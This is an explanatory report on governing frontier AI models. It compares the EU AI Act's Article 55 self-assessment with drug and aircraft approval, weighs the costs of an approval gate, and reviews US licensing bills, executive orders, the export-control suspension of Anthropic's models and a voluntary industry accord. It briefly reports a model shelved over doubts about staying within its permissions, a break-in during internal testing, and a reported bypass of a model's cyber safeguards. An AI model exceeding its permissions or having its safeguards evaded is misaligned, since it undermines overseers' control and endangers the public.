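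That is a large effect for a duty to write a plan, but the data came from the factories' own reports, so some of the fall could reflect changes in reporting. Factories also often save money by wasting fewer chemicals, whereas delaying a model usually costs an AI developer money. And factories could check whether a plan was working by measuring the pounds of chemicals they released. Bennear's result makes it hard to dismiss Article 55 merely because companies write their own plans, but it gives little reason to expect a 30% reduction in catastrophic risk.

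### Which premises survive

Providers that follow the Code only partly control their testing. They choose the methods and the outside evaluators, but they must meet scientific standards and normally cannot do all the testing themselves. The AI Office also sees their general rules before a model's release, though it may not receive the case for that particular model until release day.

The other three premises still hold. The provider sets the limit, judges whether its model meets it and profits if the answer is yes. External evaluators, random samples and fines for false information improve the evidence, but the provider still makes the judgement. Companies have sometimes judged against their own interests, as Anthropic did with Mythos, but they have also rewritten their limits under competitive pressure.

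The release decision under the Code can therefore fairly be called documented self-assessment, but the regime as a whole goes further because the Commission can demand the evidence, test the model itself and punish a breach. The critics' case is stronger for companies that have not signed the Code, such as Meta. Article 55 by itself does not explicitly require them to use external evaluators or send the AI Office a Model Report, so the Commission would have to ask them for evidence that signatories have promised to provide.

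## Would approval like that for medicines work for AI models?

Pharmaceutical companies test their own products, much as AI developers do, but a public authority then decides whether they may sell them. The EU could give an authority the same power over AI models, and providers would have to show that a model is safe enough before releasing it. It is less clear what evidence the authority could rely on, because a general-purpose model has no fixed use and changes often. A rule that applied only at the point of sale would also miss models that companies use internally.

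### How a medicine reaches the market

In the United States, a company first tests a candidate drug in the laboratory and in animals. Before giving it to people, the company must send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its animal data, manufacturing details and trial plans. The FDA has 30 days to review them and can order a "clinical hold" if, for example, volunteers would face an unreasonable risk. Such holds are rare, according to the FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research. In the EU, the countries where a trial will take place must authorise it.

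Three phases of trials follow. The figures are the FDA's.

| Phase | Participants | Typical length | Main purpose | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | Find a tolerable dose and short-term side effects | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | Look for signs of benefit and more side effects | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | Show whether the drug benefits patients | About 25–30% |

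Multiplying the shares gives the proportion of drugs that get through all three phases:

0.70 × 0.33 × 0.25 ≈ 5.8%

0.70 × 0.33 × 0.30 ≈ 6.9%

Other estimates are somewhat higher. *Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026) collected published figures covering six decades and found that about 80–91% of drugs entering trials failed, so 9–20% reached the market. It put the average time to develop a successful drug at more than 13 years. Estimates of the success rate depend on the data used. *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2018) warned that earlier estimates relied on fairly small samples from industry-curated databases.

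A company with good results then applies for permission to sell the medicine. In the EU, most new and innovative medicines go to the European Medicines Agency (EMA), where two expert committee members from different countries lead separate assessments. The committee can send the company questions, and a major objection that the company cannot resolve rules out approval. The review takes up to 210 "active" days. With pauses for the company's answers, it usually lasts about a year, according to EMA's *The evaluation of medicines, step-by-step*.

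The committee votes on whether the medicine's benefits outweigh its risks for the intended patients. The European Commission then has 67 days to make the binding decision. The Commission therefore already decides whether a new cancer drug may go on sale, but it may be unable to stop the first release of an AI model.

Approval can come with conditions. If a disease is life-threatening and has no satisfactory treatment, or is very rare, the company may start selling the medicine on less complete evidence and supply the rest later. The company and the regulator also agree in advance how to manage and monitor the remaining risks, and the authorities keep monitoring the medicine's safety once it is on sale. Regulators do refuse some applications, and in a 2015 analysis that EMA cites, about a quarter of applicants received a negative opinion.

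### The company still runs the trials

Drug companies largely choose and carry out their own tests, the same arrangement that critics of Article 55 object to for AI models. The FDA gives companies "wide latitude in clinical trial design" and does not make them follow its suggestions. But it sees the plan before the trial and the data afterwards, and the drug stays off the market if the data are inconclusive.

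The standard for medicines is also less fixed than the comparison suggests, because "benefits outweigh risks" is a judgement and regulators sometimes change the evidence they ask for. In February 2026 two senior FDA officials announced that one well-controlled trial, with confirmatory evidence, would normally be enough for a new drug, instead of the two the agency had long asked for. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, reported that former officials were worried about how the agency had developed and announced the policy. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *One and Done* points out that the law had not required two trials since 1997. Unlike a drug company, which must meet the FDA's standard, an AI provider can loosen its own acceptance criteria.

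The EU could therefore adopt the main feature of medicines approval without replacing the testing that providers already do. The Model Report could serve as the application. The provider would have to submit it earlier and wait for a decision, and an authority would judge it by a standard the provider had not written.

### The case for copying it

The idea has support from people who disagree about much else. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work helped create modern AI, called for FDA-style approval in October 2026 (Shibu, *He Helped Create Modern AI*, 2026). He said that the work needed to convince the FDA costs around a billion dollars, and that AI should face at least that kind of requirement (凤凰网, *AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制*, 2026). In May, Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to Donald Trump, had said that companies should release models once they were "proven safe, just like an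 FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). But the order that Trump signed in June did not make approval compulsory.

*Safe before sale*, a 2023 report by Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute, used 20 expert interviews and a literature review to compare foundation models (roughly the AI Act's general-purpose models) with the FDA's highest-risk class of medical devices. It concluded that the models were at least as complex as the devices and that their risks could be just as severe. It recommended an approval gate before sale, with third-party audits and the burden of proof on the developer, and a second gate for high-risk applications. Its main reason was that many products depend on the same model, so one flaw can spread to all of them.

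The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) takes no position on whether the United States needs a new AI agency, but it makes two useful arguments for requiring approval before deployment. First, approval creates a stronger incentive than fines, because a drug company that fails to satisfy the FDA cannot sell its drug, whereas a large technology company can treat fines as part of its budget. Second, it is much harder for the FDA to act against a drug once people are using it.

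The other argument for a gate is that it would encourage companies to learn more about their models. Drug companies learned a great deal about how drugs work because they needed that evidence to enter the market. An AI company that had to persuade a sceptical regulator would similarly have a reason to pay for better tests. This may be the best argument, because it would hold even if the regulator hardly ever refused a model.

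American drug law grew out of a disaster in which a company had chosen the wrong tests. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for AI approval, recounts how a manufacturer in 1937 checked a liquid medicine for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity. The medicine contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to recover what was left. From 1938 companies had to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, and from 1962 evidence of effectiveness as well. Laboratories in 1937 could already test for the poison, but nobody yet has a test that reliable for some dangers of AI.

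An approval authority would also need far more staff than the AI Office has. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that Britain's civil aviation regulator employs over 1,000 people, about seven times as many as the whole AI Office, and argues that an EU agency for AI should be much better funded than that regulator. The institute also warns that high compliance costs could favour large companies and that regulators might depend too heavily on the industry's expertise.

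Political pressure is another risk. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) expects an approval agency to punish companies the government dislikes. He still considers a formal process better than the informal vetting he saw in Washington, because an agency bound by law has to give technical reasons that companies can challenge. In Europe, the pressure could just as easily be to approve models, since Trump has threatened tariffs over earlier EU fines.

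### Where a model differs from a medicine

The EMA weighs a medicine's benefits and risks for a particular group of patients. A general-purpose model might be used both to write software and to answer medical questions, and its provider cannot list every use. The AI Now Institute therefore thinks FDA-style review suits finished applications better than the models underlying them. For those models, it thinks identifying all possible harms in advance may be intractable, and it suggests that financial regulation may be a better guide.

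However, reviewing applications would miss some of the most serious dangers. Someone planning a cyberattack can use a general chatbot or a downloaded copy of the model instead of an approved hospital or banking product. To address such dangers, an authority would have to examine the model itself, perhaps only for a few specified harms.

A model's behaviour also depends on what people do with it. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) contrasts a drug, which has a known formula, with a model that behaves differently after further training, under malicious prompts or when connected to other systems. The article makes an exception for cybersecurity, because testers can check fairly objectively whether a model has exploited a software flaw. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that companies can release models in many ways, which makes the effects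 of a release harder to predict.

Models have no obvious equivalent of a dose. In phase 1 trials, researchers adjust the amount of a drug to learn how much the body can tolerate. A company can release a model to 1,000 people before releasing it to a million, but a single answer could be enough to help an attacker, and there may be no attackers among the first 1,000 users.

Control groups work for some questions about AI. Researchers can give a model to half the volunteers in a trial and see whether they complete a task more often than the rest. But researchers can't compare a society that has the model with an otherwise identical society that doesn't, so they can learn little from such a trial about effects on elections or the job market.

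Rare harms are difficult to detect even in medicine. If a side effect strikes one patient in 10,000, the chance that a trial with 3,000 participants includes at least one case is:

1 − 0.9999^3,000 ≈ 26%

Medicines regulators can accept that some side effects will be discovered only after approval, because a side effect usually harms one patient at a time and monitoring can reveal the pattern before many people are harmed. A single misuse of an AI model could harm thousands of people at once. Attackers also search for weaknesses deliberately, so trouble-free use by many ordinary people is poor evidence that a model is safe.

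A drug's active ingredient stays the same for years, but a year-long review of an AI model might also end with the authority approving a version that its provider had already replaced. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) expects an AI approval scheme to be more flexible than earlier ones, because lawmakers could leave detailed rules to an agency. The agency might then update the rules faster, but that would not by itself speed up reviews.

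EU law already offers some ways to handle updates. A company needs new approval for major changes to an approved medicine but can notify the authorities of many minor ones. For high-risk AI systems, the AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which excludes changes that the provider planned in the original assessment. An approval authority could similarly agree in advance which updates a provider may make without new approval. It would have to define those updates by their effect on the model's abilities, since a small amount of extra training can remove a safeguard.

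AI approval wouldn't need to take 13 years either. For medicines, much of that time goes into laboratory work and trials on people, whereas the Code treats 20 business days as enough for most model tests. EMA's review is a closer comparison, but AI approval would have to be several times faster than that.

### Some gates are much weaker than others

The conformity assessment for high-risk AI systems shows that a gate can involve little outside control. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) cites an estimate that the original proposal for the Act would class 5–15% of the EU's AI market as high-risk. Most providers of systems for sensitive uses such as hiring or education may assess their own systems. They check their quality management and technical documentation against the Act's requirements, sign a declaration and attach the CE mark, which the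 EU uses to show that products conform to its rules. Third-party assessment mainly applies to certain biometric systems and to AI in products that already need it, such as many medical devices.

Aircraft certification can also depend heavily on the manufacturer, even though it looks much stricter. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new type of aircraft before airlines can fly it. The FAA lets some of the manufacturer's employees check compliance on its behalf, because they know the aircraft best and the agency has too few engineers to check everything.

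Boeing employees did much of the certification work for the 737 MAX, which the FAA approved in 2017. The aircraft had new software, MCAS, that could push its nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. During development Boeing gave MCAS much more power over the aircraft, but key FAA officials did not fully understand the change. Crashes in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019 killed 346 people. A congressional investigation blamed Boeing for concealing information and the FAA for poor oversight of the work it had delegated. Congress tightened the rules on delegation in December 2020.

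*Certified Safe* bases its AI scheme on the FAA's process and cites just two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024 as evidence that the process works. That figure leaves out the 737 MAX crashes because foreign airlines were flying the planes. Aviation's overall safety record is still excellent, probably in large part because of certification. But a regulator that relies on the manufacturer's engineers can approve a dangerous product without understanding it.

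| Product | Who does most of the testing | Who decides before sale | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| New medicine in the EU | The company | The Commission, on EMA's advice | Benefits must outweigh risks |
| New aircraft type in the US | The manufacturer | The FAA, partly through the manufacturer's employees | Official airworthiness rules |
| High-risk AI system needing outside assessment | The provider, with checks by an outside body | An outside body | The AI Act's requirements |
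| Other high-risk AI systems | The provider | The provider | The AI Act's requirements |
| AI model under Article 55 and the Code | The provider, usually with external evaluators | The provider | The provider's own acceptance criteria |

Like the FAA, an AI Office with a few dozen safety specialists would be tempted to delegate. If it approved models mainly by reading the provider's tests, providers would wait longer, but the office might not catch many additional dangerous models. Its power under Article 92 to test models itself would matter more under an approval system than it does now.

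### Models that never reach the market

Medicines law applies long before a drug goes on sale, because researchers need permission to give it to the first volunteer. An AI law that copied only the final approval would leave out this earlier control. A company could train a dangerous model, give it to thousands of employees and use it to run experiments without applying to sell it.

The AI Act has this gap because Article 2(8) excludes pre-market work. The article makes an exception for "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines that phrase only for AI systems tested for their intended purpose. Similarly, "putting into service" includes a developer's own use of its AI *system*, but the Act has no equivalent term for a *model*. The Commission therefore has to argue that some internal use counts as placing the model on the market.

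The gap matters more now that companies are holding back models. 凤凰网 reported that by October 2026 OpenAI had shelved its newest model after tests raised concerns about whether it followed instructions and stayed within its permissions. Axios reported in November that OpenAI and Anthropic both had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

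The break-in at Hugging Face happened during internal testing, before a gate at the point of sale would have applied. Such a gate would still appear to have worked in these cases, since the public never got the models. A slow approval process could increase the risk of such incidents, because companies would have longer to use their strongest models internally before release.

Several proposals would therefore start earlier. Under *Certified Safe*, which lists unauthorised internal use as a main challenge for enforcement, a company would go through these steps:

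1. It obtains permission to train any model above a computing threshold, after submitting a timeline, an estimate of how the model's abilities will develop, and proof of its security measures.
2. During monitored training, the regulator sets requirements for release, and the company plans an experiment to meet each one.
3. After training, the company runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
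4. If the model passes, the regulator issues a document that sets out how the company may release it and which safeguards must continue.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests introducing approval gradually. Companies would first notify the government of large training runs, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually need approval for some runs, as they do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. The EU has already taken the first step with the notification duty in Article 52.

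A regulator deciding whether to permit training would have to judge a forecast, because the model would not exist yet. A check before internal use would give testers a model to examine before the company relied on it. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, discusses a narrower version in which companies would evaluate internal models before using them to develop successors. He is generally cautious about new regulation but finds this idea more practical than a ban on self-improving AI. He questions who would set the criteria and who would decide whether a model was safe enough.

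The FDA's 30-day review suggests one possible design. A company would notify the AI Office before giving a new model to its staff, and could go ahead after 30 days unless the office ordered a hold. This would be much lighter than full approval, but hard for the EU to impose, because most leading developers train and use their models in the United States. The EU can set conditions for access to its market, but it has little control over what a company does in California with a model it never offers to Europeans.

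### When is a gate worth its cost?

Opponents of approval point out that delay also does harm. The Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* argues that the FDA has held back promising medicines and that AI would suffer in the same way. A simple inequality can help to compare that cost with the harm that a gate might prevent. A gate is worth having if:

p × d × H > (1 − p) × f × B + D

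- p is the chance that a model is dangerous even though its provider wants to release it;
- d is the detection rate, the share of those dangerous models that the authority would stop;
- H is the harm avoided by stopping one, beyond what a later withdrawal would have prevented;
- f is the false-alarm rate, the share of safe models that the authority would wrongly refuse;
- B is the benefit lost with each wrongly refused model;
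- D is the cost of review and delay for each model.

All the numbers that follow are illustrative. Suppose that 1% of the models that providers want to release are dangerous, the authority would catch 60% of them, and stopping one would avoid €100 billion of harm. The expected benefit of the gate, per model, is:

0.01 × 0.60 × €100 billion = €600 million

Suppose also that the authority would wrongly refuse 10% of safe models, at a loss of €2 billion each, and that every review would take three months and cost €100 million a month. The expected cost is:

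0.99 × 0.10 × €2 billion + 3 × €100 million = €498 million

The gate is barely worth its cost, and small changes in the assumptions reverse the result. If the authority caught only 40% of dangerous models, the benefit would fall to €400 million. If each review took a year, as it does for medicines, the cost would rise to about €1.4 billion, and the gate would be worth its cost only if the harm avoided exceeded about €233 billion.

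The authority's detection rate may well be lower than it first appears, because the provider will already have stopped the models that failed its own tests. The authority has to find the dangers those tests missed, and if it uses the same tests, it will probably miss many of them too.

The harm avoided by the gate depends on what the Commission could still do after release. If withdrawing the model would prevent 80% of the damage, the gate would prevent only the remaining €20 billion, and its expected benefit would drop to €120 million. For a model with published parameters, which nobody can take back, the harm avoided stays close to €100 billion. Harm from internal use counts only if the gate applies before that use begins.

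Much of the disagreement about approval comes down to p and H. A chance of 1 in 100,000 of losing €100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output, gives the same expected benefit as the first example:

0.00001 × 0.60 × €100 trillion = €600 million

Nobody can measure a probability that small for a technology this new. People who take extinction seriously will find almost any delay worthwhile, while people who consider it fanciful will see only the drawbacks. A gate may also lower p, because providers who expect a hard examination have a reason to build safer models.

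The EU could require approval only for models that are clearly more capable than those already on the market, or whose parameters the provider intends to publish. A cheaper version of an approved model could skip the review, much as the Code already reduces the work for "similarly safe or safer" models.

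## What do licensing proposals ask for, and what has the United States tried?

A licensing law would forbid companies from developing or releasing certain AI models without official permission. Politicians and researchers in the United States have proposed such laws since 2023, but Congress has not passed one. In 2026 the US government asked companies to voluntarily let it test their models. That June it used export law to force Anthropic to take two models offline.

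### The proposals of 2023

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities. It could take the licence away from a company that did not meet its safety standards. Two years later, Senator Ted Cruz asked him about a "heavy-handed" prior approval process like the EU's, and Altman replied that it would be disastrous. (The EU has no such process for general-purpose models.)

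*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, distinguishes a licence to deploy a model widely from a licence to develop one. A company would get and keep a deployment licence by showing that it met specified safety standards, much as companies do in other high-risk industries. The paper warns that licensing deployment may not be enough, because someone could steal or leak a dangerous model before its release.

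The paper did not recommend licensing for the models of 2023, because the burden might have been disproportionate to the risk. It argued that licensing may become justified if models could pose risks to public safety above a high threshold of severity. That condition looks much closer to being met now that OpenAI has put one of its models in its "Critical" category for cybersecurity. People who opposed licensing in 2023 only because it was premature may now need a different reason to oppose it.

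In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework for a law under which an independent oversight body would license companies that develop advanced general-purpose models or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a company would need programmes for managing risks, testing models before deployment and reporting incidents. The body could also audit applicants.

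### A bill that requires a test but not a pass

The two senators' later bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), requires developers to take part in testing but does not require approval. However, Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, reported that developers would have to submit information about their models to the Energy Department for "testing and approval before deployment".

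It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. Their developers must join a federal testing programme and hand over code, training data and parameters on request. A developer that refuses may not release its model and faces a fine of at least $1 million a day. Those that cooperate receive a report on the risks and may then release their models whatever the report concludes.

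The programme could still lead to licensing. Within 360 days of enactment, the Energy Secretary would have to recommend to Congress a permanent oversight system, including licensing requirements based on the test results. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a commentary from a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI, welcomed the bill mainly because it would create an institution that understands what is happening in the field.

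The bill would give officials much better evidence before a release than Article 55 does, because they would run tests themselves, but it would give them no clearer power to refuse the release.

### Licensing the regulators

Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose that governments license private regulators instead of AI models. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic. Their scheme has four parts:

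1. The government sets the outcome it wants, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents for self-driving cars.
2. Private companies apply for a licence to regulate, and must show that their methods achieve that outcome.
3. AI companies have to buy the services of a licensed regulator, which can set requirements, monitor compliance and penalise violations.
4. The government audits the private regulators against the outcome.

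The argument for this proposal is that legislatures struggle to turn broad aims into technical rules, so they leave the details to standards bodies in which industry has a large role. Those details often involve choices about values, such as how much risk to accept for faster progress, and voters cannot hold a standards body to account for them. Under the proposal, the government would make those choices and private regulators would compete to find the best technical methods.

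Competition could also make regulators lenient, because AI companies would choose and pay them. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis. Government audits are supposed to prevent this, and they might work well for car accidents, which are common enough to count. They would work much less well for catastrophes. Suppose that AI companies under a lax regulator have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and those under a strict regulator have a 0.1% chance. The chances of getting through ten years without one are:

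Lax regulator: 0.99^10 ≈ 90%

Strict regulator: 0.999^10 ≈ 99%

Both regulators would probably have a clean record, so the government would have to judge their methods instead. That requires much of the technical expertise it hoped to get from the private sector. Hadfield and Clark accept that regulatory markets will not work in all circumstances.

### The FRONTIER Act

A U.S. House bill, Republican Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would apply a version of this idea to the largest AI developers. The Commerce Department would license "independent verification organizations", and a developer would have to hire one if, over three years, it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

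The verifier would judge whether the developer's safeguards are adequate, including for models the developer uses only internally. The standard resembles the one for medicines in that a model's anticipated benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

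The verifier would report at least every six months, to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not negotiate a milder version first. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems, and the verifier would have another seven to say whether that is enough. But under the verification rules, a company would not have to wait for a favourable report before releasing a model.

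The bill's strongest power is an emergency order that would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The order would take effect as soon as the company received it. The European Commission's interim measures require evidence that a company has broken the law, and it is doubtful whether they apply to unreleased models. The American order would have neither limitation, but the government would still have to show that a model is dangerous.

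### Other bills, and how the proposals compare

In September 2026, senators were negotiating another bill, which would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The bill would also override state AI laws, so a weak federal standard could leave some Americans with less protection than they have now.

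Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a more radical plan by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

The table compares the more detailed proposals.

| Proposal | Who or what needs permission | On what evidence | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, 2023 | AI efforts above a capability threshold | Compliance with safety standards | A new federal agency |
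| *Frontier AI Regulation*, 2023 | Wide deployment of a frontier model, and perhaps its development | Compliance with safety standards | A licensing authority |
| Blumenthal and Hawley's framework, 2023 | Developers of advanced or high-risk models | Risk management, testing and incident reporting | An independent oversight body |
| Blumenthal and Hawley's bill, 2025 | No approval needed, but the developer must join federal testing | Participation, whatever the results | Nobody, if the developer cooperates |
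| Hadfield and Clark, 2026 | Private regulators | Ability to achieve outcomes the government sets | The government |
| FRONTIER Act, 2026 | Private verifiers | Independence and adequate methods | The Commerce Department, which can also suspend a model in an emergency |

Only the three proposals from 2023 would require developers to get permission based on their safety standards or practices. The later ones in the table rely on testing, outside verification or emergency powers. Politicians have become more willing to intervene as models have become more dangerous, but this has not led to a detailed bill for routine approval.

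### A voluntary review of up to 30 days

The Trump administration had opposed most AI regulation until Anthropic announced Mythos. The model helped inspire a planned order on AI safety, but Trump backed away from the order, according to *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026). Trump signed a revised order on 2 June.

Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, calls the signed text nearly identical to a draft that leaked on 22 May. One important change cut the government's maximum time with a model from 90 days to 30 before the developer releases it to other trusted partners. Some in the industry had wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR.

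Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), government agencies develop classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers may then give the government early access and work with it to choose the trusted partners that get the model next.

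No step in this process lets the government refuse a release. The order states that nothing in that section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The review therefore takes place before release but is not binding, and a developer can decline to take part. It is also much narrower than the Code's risk assessment, because the tests that decide which models it covers concern cyberattacks and not, for example, biological weapons.

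The officials who run the tests could still influence a release. A company that went ahead after the National Security Agency warned it of a serious danger would struggle to defend itself if something went wrong. The 30 days come before release to trusted partners, so the public release might come even later.

The administration had finished the detailed framework by 3 August but would not describe its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Two days later, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cited three people familiar with the policy who said it would not apply to models with downloadable parameters.

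There is a case for the exemption, since the exempted open models were less capable than the best American models, and reviewing them would have burdened companies that compete with Chinese developers. But it makes little sense as a permanent rule. An open model capable enough to count as a covered frontier model would need review more urgently than a closed one, because nobody could withdraw it after release. The AI Act, by contrast, denies its open-source exemption to models with systemic risk.

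The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Keeping the cyber tests secret is reasonable, because attackers could learn from them and companies could train models to pass them. The case for keeping the procedure secret seems weaker, because outsiders need it to judge whether the government treats companies equally.

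### How the government stopped a released model

On 12 June, ten days after the order ruled out creating a licence under its review scheme, the Commerce Department used a different law to require Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees.

Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon and did not give specific details of the government's concern. European customers lost access, and the Commission had no part in the decision.

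The order and the licence were less contradictory than they look. The ban on licensing applied only to what the order's own section on frontier models authorised, and another section preserved the powers that departments already had. The Commerce Department relied on two of these, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis:

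- a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security;
- a regulation that lets the department inform a company that it needs a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach foreign military intelligence.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department fairly regularly sends "is-informed" letters to companies that sell chips and chip-making equipment to China. Those letters usually concern particular customers, but the letter to Anthropic covered every foreign national in the world, which was unprecedented.

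The order was also legally doubtful. Mayer Brown points out that the department had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its parameters or source code, as controlled technology. The department had said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

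The facts were also disputed. According to public reports, a US company had told officials about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards and access dangerous cyber capabilities. Anthropic replied that the technique it had seen exposed only a few minor, known flaws, and that other public models could also find them. Anthropic, the US government and others had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours before launch. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but the government did not publish evidence that would have let outsiders check.

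On 26 June the department allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. DW reported that the department withdrew the controls altogether about three weeks after imposing them, and Anthropic said that Fable 5 would return worldwide the next day. In Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attributed the decision to a new evaluation of the risk that the models would fall into the wrong hands. The withdrawal presumably left the court little to decide in the lawsuit, so the legal questions may remain open until the department imposes similar controls again.

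OpenAI never received a similar order, perhaps because it cooperated. At the government's request, it began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 on the day of the partial exemption, and it described the preview as a short-term step. A request is hard to refuse when a competitor has just lost two products overnight, so the system was probably less voluntary in practice than its formal terms suggested.

The episode shows that a government can stop a released model within hours if the developer is in its jurisdiction. In the hypothetical EU case where a model helped attackers break into hospitals, the Commission needed 140 days from the first alert to request a withdrawal. But the United States was faster partly because it skipped what the slower process is meant to provide, such as a hearing and a published standard.

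Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". This is close to asking for a licensing law, or at least for an emergency power like the one in the FRONTIER Act.

### From government tests to hired auditors

The administration turned to self-regulation on 29 September, when Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes xAI, signed a voluntary accord. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised "robust internal controls", an external auditor to assess whether those controls work, and a board committee to evaluate the auditor's reports.

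Trump called the accord "morally binding". Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, quote him saying that the companies are "going to be policing each other". The accord leaves room for turning the promises into law later, but Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the country is sticking to self-regulation for now.

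The accord had no deadlines until early December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that each company has now agreed to do the following by 31 December 2026:

- form an internal team to monitor model safety;
- hire an external auditor;
- announce a timetable for technical safety controls.

By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

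Meta signed this accord but not the EU's Code, while Amazon and Microsoft signed the Code but not the accord. For Meta, the accord adds an outside check that it had not promised in Europe. The check may be fairly weak, because an auditor can assess whether a company's controls work without asking whether they are strict enough. External evaluators under the Code at least have to test the model.

### Objections to licensing

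Opponents of licensing include developers of open models, some AI researchers and free-market think tanks such as the American Enterprise Institute. A common objection is that licences protect dominant companies, because they can best afford to comply. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the research group Google Brain, argued in 2023 that some large companies were spreading fears of human extinction from AI because they would rather not compete with open-source models.

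The secret American framework shows how this can happen even without a licence. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that large companies had read the rules, while the government had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the rules.

Lawmakers can answer much of this objection by exempting smaller companies. No ordinary start-up would come near the $10 billion in spending that triggers verification under the FRONTIER Act. But a company that built a dangerous model cheaply would also escape verification, although an emergency order could still apply if the model had used more than 10^26 operations.

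A related worry is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The bill requires verifiers to show that they are independent of the AI industry. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. These rules are sensible, but only a handful of developers may be large enough to need a verifier, and a verifier that upset one of them could lose much of its income.

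Londoño's fear that governments will punish companies they dislike came up in Anthropic's case. Just Security notes that some people suspected the government of targeting Anthropic, because the Department of War had designated it a supply-chain risk in February. No one can test that suspicion without the government's evidence. But the case is a poor argument against a licensing law, since no such law existed, and Londoño himself prefers a formal process to informal vetting.

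Delay was at the centre of the negotiations over the June order. Suppose that a company's best model stays ahead of the competition for 180 days. The possible review periods would take up these shares of that time:

14 ÷ 180 ≈ 8%

30 ÷ 180 ≈ 17%

90 ÷ 180 = 50%

Companies understandably fought the 90-day version, since a company could lose its lead while waiting for review. A compulsory system would reduce that loss by making all its competitors wait too, whereas under a voluntary system the most cautious company may lose the most.

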